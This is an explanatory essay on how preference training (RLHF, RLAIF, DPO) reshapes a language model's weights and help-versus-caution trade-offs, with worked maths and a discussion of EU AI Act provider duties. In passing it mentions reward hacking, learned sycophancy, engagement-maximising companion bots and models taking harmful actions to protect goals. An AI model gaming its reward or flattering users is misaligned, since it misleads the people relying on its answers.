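# How reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback changes a model's trade-offs, and when that counts as a substantial modification

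## The claim and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) further trains a finished language model using people's rankings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model ranks the answers instead, usually following a list of written principles. Developers use both methods to shape how a chatbot behaves, such as how readily it helps and how cautious it is. The methods also raise a legal question in the European Union, because the company that does this training may not be the one that built the model.

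Suppose a company wants to sell a companion chatbot. It downloads another firm's open model, shows paid raters pairs of answers to thousands of messages, and asks which answer in each pair is warmer. It trains the model on their choices until most of its answers are warm, then puts the result on the European market as an app under its own name. Is that still the model the company downloaded? If the app gives someone dangerous advice, is the firm that built the model responsible, or the company that made it warmer?

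Real companies do something close to this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta reworked its own open model, Llama 3.1, over 15 versions for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, and those rankings were the main training signal for each new version. In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on Meta's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth. But Meta also made the original model, so the question of which firm is responsible doesn't arise. Character.AI, whose whole business is chatbot characters, is closer to the imagined case. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), it said that it would make more use of other firms' models alongside its own, and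 that this would free resources for the later stages of training.

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which is the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The companion company is a downstream modifier, meaning it changes a general-purpose model made by someone else. A modifier can itself become a provider, but the Act is vague about when. The law firm Orrick went further in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), writing that the Act does not address who is responsible for compliance once somebody modifies such a model.

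### Weights and pre-training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a design for calculating with them. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the training data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. At two bytes per weight, the larger version fills a file of about 64 gigabytes.

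To answer a message, a computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Qualities such as warmth and caution depend on billions of weights acting together rather than on any single one, so developers change them by training and hardly ever by editing weights directly.

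Calling a model open usually means that its maker has published the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then train the model further and save the altered weights as a new file. The original file stays the same, so a court or regulator could in principle ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers.

The weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest training run, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next token. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Ettinger and colleagues did this with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. They then trained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, with a large share of mathematics and code, and after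 that on long documents.

The product of all this is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much use as an assistant. A base model, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, treats an instruction as text to complete, not as a command to execute. Give it the line "Write to the landlord about the heating" and it may well add a second item to the to-do list. (The boundary has become blurrier than this suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo's base training, to prepare the model for what was coming.)

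### Post-training

Post-training is all training after pre-training. In a 2024 description quoted in *Lecture 13*, part of a course on RLHF, the AI company Anthropic called it the part that turns the model "from a predictive text model into an AI assistant".

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The companion company could commission a few thousand affectionate replies, train on them, and do no further training.

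Preference training generally comes next. The developer takes two or more answers to the same message, a person or an AI model ranks them, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training target as the ranking, rather than the curated answer used in SFT. Because nobody has to write a good answer at this stage, preference training suits a quality like warmth, which most people can recognise more easily than they can produce on demand. RLHF and RLAIF are forms of preference training that use a reward model, a second model that learns from the rankings to score any answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is another form, but it has no reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the ranked pairs.

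Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score, for example by testing whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 chose this method over RLHF because every task in their training set could be checked unambiguously, and they could do without a reward model whose errors might mislead the training. No such check exists for warmth, and Nie and colleagues make the same point about social chatbots in general, whose goals they describe as ambiguous and subjective.

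A company that wants a better companion therefore has to fall back on rankings or on its users' behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. Chai, another companion-chatbot company, states in the timeline on its website that in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to make chat sessions less likely to end. A person may keep talking because the conversation is doing them good or because they cannot stop.

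The stages use very different amounts of data. For the 7-billion-weight chat version of Olmo 3, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples for SFT, 260,000 ranked pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These counts are not directly comparable with the trillions of tokens in pre-training, because one example may contain hundreds or thousands of tokens, but post-training still uses far less data.

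The order of the stages isn't fixed either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open model that made reinforcement learning for reasoning famous, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again and reinforcement learning again. The second round of SFT used the best answers from the first round of reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started from another firm's open base model, much as the companion company does. It ran the stages with verifiable rewards early and most of those with softer, model-judged rewards late, to limit the time the model had to learn to get high scores without giving better answers. The Olmo developers trained some experimental versions by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no SFT or preference training.

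Makers of open models often release a finished chat version alongside the base model, and if the companion company is in a hurry, it will start from the chat version. The maker has usually already put that version through its own preference training, including any training meant to make it cautious. In that case, the company's rankings change weights that the maker's preference training has already shaped.

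Some starting models seem to take on a new character more easily than others. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, reports that some base models, including Qwen, have more rigid personalities that are harder to train away than those of Llama or Gemma. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that these training methods can instil any trait in a model, good or bad.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

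The company had cheaper ways to get a warmer chatbot. It could have written a system prompt, a standing instruction that the app places before every conversation, asking for affectionate replies. It could have set up retrieval, in which the app finds relevant documents, such as notes from a user's earlier chats, and gives them to the model with the new message. Or it could have changed the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a low temperature the computer almost always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable ones more often.

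Any of these can change the answers, sometimes a great deal, without changing the weights. If the company deletes the system prompt, the old behaviour returns in the next conversation. Preference training changes the weights, so to undo it the company would have to restore the old weights or train the model again.

A company can also use feedback from users without changing the chat model's weights. In early experiments, Chai trained a reward model on human feedback and used it to choose one of several answers from GPT-J 6B, an open model, to show the user. Chai reports that this raised user retention by more than 30%, though GPT-J's weights did not change. A user would have noticed a more engaging chatbot but could not have told whether Chai had retrained the model or only filtered its answers.

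Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular money-saving technique, normally counts as fine-tuning even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. It counts because it trains a small additional set of weights, which the computer combines with the originals whenever the model runs, and this changes the numbers that determine the model's answers.

The distinction between weights and everything around them roughly matches the one between models and systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, while a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In the paper's opening example, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying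 model because it found that components of the app had drawn out the behaviour. The imagined companion company would be in a different position because it altered the model as well as building an app around it.

### Hacker and Holweg's claim

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, try to establish which of these changes should turn a modifier into a provider. They rank the common techniques from lowest to highest: prompts, settings such as temperature, retrieval, customised chatbots that combine retrieval with elaborate prompts, fine-tuning of every kind, and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They consider techniques that leave the weights unchanged generally insubstantial, unless the change introduces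 a major risk. For example, a system prompt that orders the model to produce hate speech could still make its author a provider. They treat light fine-tuning on limited data the same way, so on their account a change to the weights is not enough by itself to shift the legal duties.

Hacker and Holweg judge feedback training more strictly. They argue that RLHF and RLAIF "generally result in a substantial modification", a term that the AI Act applies to certain changes in high-risk AI systems and that they extend by analogy to general-purpose models. In their view, whoever does the training must then count as a new provider, unless testing shows that the model's risk profile (the kinds of harm it can cause, with their likelihood and severity) has remained stable. They give three reasons. First, feedback training changes the weights and can reshape how the model handles trade-offs, meaning how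 much of one value, such as caution, it gives up for another, such as helpfulness, when no available answer serves both. Second, it typically takes a lot of computation, and they think it may even exceed one third of what the original training needed, the threshold that the EU's AI Office had proposed for treating a modifier as a provider. Third, it can alter the model's behaviour in sensitive situations. Their example is a chatbot that occasionally gives suicidal advice after its developers left psychological warning signs out of the feedback training.

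## How rankings of answers become changes in a model's weights

Training a model means changing its weights, so the starting point of Hacker and Holweg's first reason, that feedback training changes the weights, is not in dispute. It is less obvious how a rater's click on the warmer of two answers can change billions of weights, or how large the change is.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in 2022, and their sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard account of RLHF. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their raters came from a narrow group, and that the trained model got worse on some benchmarks even though its developers mixed pre-training updates into the process.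 Developers have since replaced most parts of that sequence, but it is still the easiest version to follow step by step.

### From rankings to scores

Suppose a user writes to the companion chatbot, "I failed my driving test again." The company has its model answer this message several times. Answer A sympathizes and asks how the user is feeling. Answer B explains how to book another test. The raters then choose Answer A, the warmer one.

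A ranking gives the winner but not the margin, and the later steps need a number. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

p(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

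The reward model that produces these scores is usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer, which returns one number instead of a probability for every token. The company trains it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A and B equally. Each recorded choice of A then pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.5, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave that choice. Once A's score is 1 higher than B's, that force has fallen to 0.27, while each choice of B pushes the other way with a force of 0.73. If 73 raters out of 100 chose A, these forces balance and the gap settles at 1.

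The calculation uses disagreement among raters to estimate how much better A is. A split of 73 to 27 produces the same gap in scores whether all the raters were unsure or 27 of them firmly dislike gushing replies. The score also combines all the reasons raters may have had, so a single number reflects several values.

Developers don't need to collect their own rankings if an existing reward model suits their purpose. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used one called ArmoRM to train Qwen and Llama models for *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*.

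### The objective and its optimum

Training the company's chatbot simply to get the highest possible scores tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from answers like those the chatbot already gives, so its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. A chatbot trained this way may end up producing strings of endearments that no rater would have liked.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before preference training. In the form given by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, training maximises

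expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it is the average of the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability) over answers that the policy gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

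This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one message. Let p(y) be the policy's probability for answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the score. The quantity to maximise is

sum over y of p(y) × [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

−β × sum over y of p(y) × log( p(y) / [ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

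The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and define best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then becomes

β log Z − β × KL(p, best).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum therefore comes when the divergence is zero, which is when the policy equals "best". The ideal trained model's probability for each answer is thus the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to 1.

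Suppose the reference model gives only the two answers about the driving test, A 20% of the time and B 80%. Its odds of giving A rather than B are 1 to 4. If A scores 1 point higher, the optimal model's odds are exp(1/β) times as high. With β at 2, A rises only to 29%. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4 and A rises to about 65%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and A rises above 99.9%.

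So the same raters and the same reward model can produce a chatbot that is still mostly businesslike or one that is warm almost every time, depending on β. Anyone trying to judge how much a company has changed a model would need to know both β and the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The solution also shows how much the result depends on the starting model. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, multiplication leaves it at zero. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, and that answer scores one point higher than the rest, its probability rises to about 2% when β is 0.1 but only to 7 in a million when β is 0.5. At moderate settings, preference training mostly redistributes probability among answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

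The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. No real network allows this, because the same weights produce the answers to every message. A change that makes the chatbot kinder about driving tests will also alter its answers to messages that no rater saw, and the formula cannot predict how.

### What one training step does

Nobody can calculate the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approach it in small steps with a method called policy gradient. The policy answers a message several times, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the quantity to minimise as

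−average of [ advantage(y) × log p(y) ],

where the average runs over answers drawn from the policy itself. The advantage is an answer's score relative to the scores of other answers to the same message. If four answers score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their advantages are +0.7, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, before any further rescaling.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the model calculates from its weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through that calculation to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the answer's log-probability would rise if that weight were slightly larger. The training program multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage, adds up the results for each weight over all the sampled answers, and moves the weight a tiny distance in the direction of its total. If increasing a weight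 would make commiserating answers more likely and curt ones less likely, the results for those answers add together and the weight moves, whereas a weight whose results cancel out barely moves. The slightly altered model then produces new answers, and the process repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

Training raises the probability of a rare answer slowly at first. If the policy produces A 20% of the time and A's reward is one point higher than B's, the average push towards A, ignoring the penalty, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.16. The push rises to 0.25 when the two answers are equally common and shrinks again as A becomes more common. If the policy never produces a warm answer, training can't reward one.

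Ouyang and colleagues used a version called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy and needs an additional network to estimate the expected score. A newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops that network and instead compares each answer with the others in its group, as in the four-answer example. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes GRPO as the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models.

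### Direct preference optimization

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution to the RLHF objective works in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log( p(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same message, so they share the same Z, and it drops out:

p(A over B) = sigmoid( β log[ p(A) / ref(A) ] − β log[ p(B) / ref(B) ] ).

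Everything on the right is a probability that a computer can calculate from the policy or the reference model. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy itself to make the recorded rankings probable, just as the company trained its reward model earlier.

The driving-test example is consistent with this. With β at 0.5, the probability of A rose from 20% to 65% at the optimum, and that of B fell from 80% to 35%. The log of 65/20 is 1.18 and the log of 35/80 is −0.82. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the original gap in scores. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, DPO and RLHF should both give A a probability of 65%.

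DPO is simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to generate any answers during training. OpenAI offers it as a service, so a modifier can change a model's weights without having the weights file. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's interface, with only 438 ranked pairs per pass through the data and β values from 2 down to 0.05. The optimum's multiplier for a one-point lead is 1.6 when β is 2 and nearly half a billion when β is 0.05.

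Sources disagree about whether DPO matches RLHF in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the two aren't equivalent, because DPO drops a constraint and so accepts every solution that RLHF accepts, plus others. The ranked pairs constrain the policy only on the answers they contain, so the policy can satisfy them all and still shift probability to an answer that no rater saw. The same work reports that, on a well-known set of dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with the rest ties. Rafailov's own test favored DPO: according to *Large Language Models*, DPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was about 61%, and PPO's was 57%. Both comparisons rely on an AI judge, and neither gap is large enough to settle the question for other models and data.

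### When an AI model does the ranking

In RLAIF, an AI model compares the answers instead of a person, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The best-known early version is constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They wrote a list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to them, and trained it on the rewrites. Then they gave an AI judge pairs of answers, each with one of the principles, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They trained a reward model on the judge's choices and used it for reinforcement learning. They used AI rankings only for harmlessness and kept human rankings for helpfulness.

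The companion company could tell an AI judge, "Choose the reply that shows more interest in the user's feelings," and have a hundred thousand rankings by the next morning. It would also have a written record of what it asked for, which it can't get from human raters' habits. But the rankings depend on how the judge interprets the instruction, and it may treat asking a lot of questions as showing interest.

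The effect of the judge's mistakes depends heavily on whether they are random. Suppose the judge reverses one pair in ten at random. The 73% preference for A shrinks to 68%, and the fitted gap in scores falls from 1 to about 0.78. The reward model still gives A the higher score, and the company could compensate for the smaller gap by lowering β.

Suppose the judge scores replies with pet names half a point higher than users would. Collecting more rankings doesn't help, because each new pair contains the same bias and the reward model only fits it more precisely. Training then increases the odds of a reply exponentially with its reward. At a β of 0.5, the extra half point multiplies the odds of a reply with a pet name, against an otherwise identical reply without one, by 2.7. At a β of 0.1, it multiplies them by 148. A bias too slight to notice in any single ranking could therefore become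 obvious in the chatbot's replies.

People make systematic mistakes too. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found human raters can favour sycophantic answers, which go along with whatever the user believes, and that reward models can learn this preference. Still, some biases cancel out across a hundred raters with different tastes, whereas a single AI judge has the same biases on every pair. Having people re-rank a sample of those pairs would catch some of the judge's errors.

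Researchers now routinely use rankings made by AI. Several of the studies of weight changes and values use UltraFeedback, a synthetic feedback dataset that Murthy and colleagues used alongside one from Anthropic. A company that downloads such a dataset to save money also adopts the preferences of the model that produced the feedback, probably without having examined them.

### Imitation, automatic checks and current practice

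Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the negative average of log p(y) over a fixed collection of answers. Unlike the policy-gradient formula, this loss has no advantage term, so training pushes the model towards every example and nothing directly penalises a bad answer. The answers also come from outside the model, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, never generates anything during SFT.

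Shenfeld and colleagues tested which of these differences matters by training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions in four ways. Two methods used the model's own answers. One was ordinary GRPO, and the other was a version that rewarded correct answers but didn't penalize wrong ones. The other two methods used ready-made answers. These were SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on good and bad answers together. At equal performance on the new task, both methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to its starting point and preserved more of its other abilities. SimPO behaved like SFT despite its negative examples, so the difference came from whether the model learned from its own output.

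"Preference training" covers both PPO, which trains on the model's own fresh answers, and DPO, which generally doesn't. So a company that runs DPO on pairs of answers written by other models shouldn't expect the limited change that Shenfeld and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same policy-gradient step, with an automatic check in place of the reward model. Developers often drop the divergence penalty too, as Miahi and Belilovsky did in their experiments. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, exp(r/β) grows without bound, but a pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same score. The optimum therefore discards the wrong answers and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy gradient without the penalty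 moves towards a solution of this kind, namely the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass.

A score for warmth has no such stopping point, because some reply is always a little warmer than the others. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to RLHF, where β and the length of training have to limit how far the model moves. This matters because most recent evidence that reinforcement learning stays near its starting point comes from mathematics, code and science questions.

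The largest laboratories publish few details of how they train their newest models. Developers that do publish them tend to combine the methods, as the Olmo 3 team did. So "feedback training" in 2026 may mean any of several procedures, which don't all change a model in the same way.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after this kind of training, covering seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In Tulu 3, an open model family trained with DPO on preference data, 81.4% of the weights were unchanged in the 8-billion-weight version and 95.2% in the 70-billion-weight version.

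Almost every weight matrix contained some changed weights, except in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals between the main steps of the calculation. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, freezing the weights that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the original runs and did at least as well overall on the tests, so training only the remaining weights was enough to produce the whole effect.

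The divergence penalty made little difference to how many weights stayed unchanged. A GRPO run with the penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and a run without it left 68.8%. The model's familiarity with the training answers mattered far more. DPO models that had not first had SFT on similar data kept only about 7% of their weights unchanged, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% unchanged. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about drift, though Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on other people's published models, whose training differed in more than one respect.

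Later work has undermined the idea of a small, separate group of active weights. Computers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that a stored weight therefore changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size, or about 0.0002 for a weight of 0.05. At the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, a single step moves a weight by about 0.000003. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy in which these steps accumulate, but after any one step about 99% of the bfloat16 weights appear unchanged, even though about 99% of them received a non-zero gradient.

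When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and no weights stayed unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise the fixed tolerance in the original count, since it can over- or understate change depending on a weight's size. With a corrected test, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Most of the apparently unchanged weights did change when the learning rate was raised. However, *The Path Not Taken* attributes only part of the pattern to rounding. Five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict, so the starting model seems to influence which weights visibly change.

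Other counts differ even more. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the typical spread of weights in its matrix, and by that standard no weights changed in either of two reinforcement-learning runs. These figures are compatible because they rest on different definitions, but "the share of weights changed" is a poor basis for a legal test, since a lawyer could argue for almost any percentage by choosing a different threshold.

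The size of the change is a better guide, and by this measure preference training usually looks modest. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the change from each training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size. The DPO and reinforcement-learning stages each changed them by less than 0.5%, and part of that may be rounding. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise finds a substantially smaller change from reinforcement learning than from SFT in two Qwen2.5 models. The exception is again *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, in which reinforcement learning changed the weights about as much as one of the two SFT versions did and slightly less than the other.

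Researchers agree less about where the changes occur. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) finds the largest changes in the big matrices that do most of the computation, and that training on school mathematics changes these matrices more than training on science questions or code. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly. Nearly all researchers find that the normalisation layers change least.

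### Small changes and their effects

Even a change of half a percent to a model's weights can have a large effect, and the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and added random changes to its weights, equal in size to those made by the maker's post-training. Accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%, whereas the maker's changes had produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

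Altaf also trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights using DPO on 10,000 ranked pairs, then trained a second copy after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the properly trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the copy did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. Yet the two sets of weight changes had the same size and almost the same shape, and their directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary runs that differed only in random seed and data sample. This evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one small model, trained fairly gently. If the result holds more widely, a regulator who compared the original file with the companion company's could establish that training had taken place, but could not tell from general measures of size and shape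 whether the model had learned to be warm or cautious, or had learned no preference.

Internal activity is more informative than raw weights. Wang and colleagues identified small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B whose activity is associated with sycophancy or with getting stuck in repetition, and tracked those patterns through training. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged pattern, the average overlap was 0.94 after DPO applied to the base model and 0.75 after SFT. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how strongly the model uses a structure it already has.

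This would fit the idea that preference training adjusts trade-offs and builds little that is new. But the comparison isn't quite fair to SFT. In the sycophancy runs, the models trained with SFT towards and away from sycophancy ended at 0.89 and 0.44 on one of the two reported measures, while the corresponding DPO models ended at 0.37 and 0.34. DPO may have preserved the structure partly because it changed the behaviour so little.

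The most practical measure compares only the model's outputs before and after training. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for what best predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In a small image-recognition network, where they could test many candidates, the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the new task explained 96%, and in language models it explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that models drift and forget less with GRPO than with SFT, but it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between drift and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which means drift explained about 27% of the variation. Some of its models drifted further than others without forgetting more.

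## What a trade-off is in a model, and how a reward score sets it

The divergence between a model's old and new outputs measures how far training has moved the model, but not in which direction. The companion chatbot could move the same distance by becoming more careful or more reckless. To tell which happened, someone has to look at cases where the chatbot can't fully meet one goal without giving up some of another.

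Suppose a user writes, "My new tablets make me dizzy. Can I skip tonight's?" Answer A explains which common tablets people can usually miss once and which they can't. Answer B tells the user to ring a pharmacist first and adds little else. A is more helpful and B is more cautious. A trade-off is the rate at which a model gives up one quality for another, here help for caution, as shown by its choices across many cases like this one.

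### An exchange rate, not an opinion or a rule

A model's trade-offs are separate from its capabilities. Giving Answer A requires medical knowledge, but a model that can write either answer still has to produce one of them. Preference training can change which one it produces without changing its score on any medical exam.

Asking a model which values it considers important doesn't reveal the exchange rate either. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, first with a standard 40-item questionnaire about human values and then with 1,440 questions built around conflicts between two values. Nine of the ten gave conformity a lower priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and all ten gave benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) a higher one. GPT-4o scored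 the answers and agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

A fixed rule can't be traded off against other goals. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which judges weigh against each other. In the paper's example, the European Union bans torture absolutely, but freedom of expression can conflict with public safety. A reward score can only approximate an absolute ban. If a forbidden answer loses 5 points and β, which sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 0.5, optimal training divides that answer's odds by about 22,000 but still leaves a small chance that the model gives it.

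Exchange rates also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had models argue one side of a conflict, for instance as a security official, and then the other, as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value ranked higher than usual when the prompt favoured it and lower when the prompt opposed it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites research in which priorities shifted when open-ended answers replaced multiple choice. Anyone comparing two versions of a model therefore needs to give both the same questions, in the same format and with the same system prompt.

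Some models may have no settled rate to compare. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), the models tested consistently put safety above autonomy and transparency, but the Gemini Flash models and phi-4 showed no clear preference between fairness and privacy more than half the time.

### What the inference assumes

A model can have trade-offs without holding values as a person does. Buyl and colleagues collect the pairs of answers on which two principles disagree and count how often the answer each principle supports is chosen. From those counts they fit a priority for every principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from results. They apply the same calculation to human raters, chatbots and reward models, which are just functions that return a number. Like a chess rating, a fitted priority predicts outcomes without describing the thinking behind them.

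Murthy and colleagues fit a more detailed description, borrowed from cognitive scientists' work on politeness. They tell a language model how many stars out of five a person privately gives a friend's cake, and have it choose which of eight phrases the person would use. People who want to be both informative and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing". From the model's choices, they estimate how much weight each of three goals would need to make those choices likely: informing the friend, pleasing the friend, and seeming to strike a certain balance between the two. They caution that these goals come from studies of people and might not be the ones that best describe a language model.

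There is some evidence of a matching structure inside models. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) could partly tell from the internal activity of five models which of two conflicting values was taking priority. Their average accuracy was 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and results were weaker when both values were protective. By altering that activity in one model, they also shifted its trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs of values they tried. An exchange rate inferred from a model's choices would still be valid without this evidence.

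### The example in numbers

Give Answer A 0.9 for help and 0.2 for caution, and Answer B 0.4 for help and 0.8 for caution. Let the total score be

help + w × caution.

The number w is the exchange rate between help and caution, the amount of help that makes up for losing one unit of caution. (It is not one of the billions of weights inside the network.) With w at 0.5, A scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and B scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so A leads by 0.2. With w at 1, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so B leads by 0.1. A has 0.5 more help than B and 0.6 less caution, so the order flips when 0.6 × w equals 0.5, at a w of about 0.83.

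Training can turn these small leads into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. When w is 0.5, the optimal odds of A are exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, so the trained chatbot gives A 88% of the time. When w is 1, the odds are exp(−0.1/0.1), or 0.37 to 1, so it gives A 27% of the time. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, the same change in w lowers A's share only from 60% to 45%.

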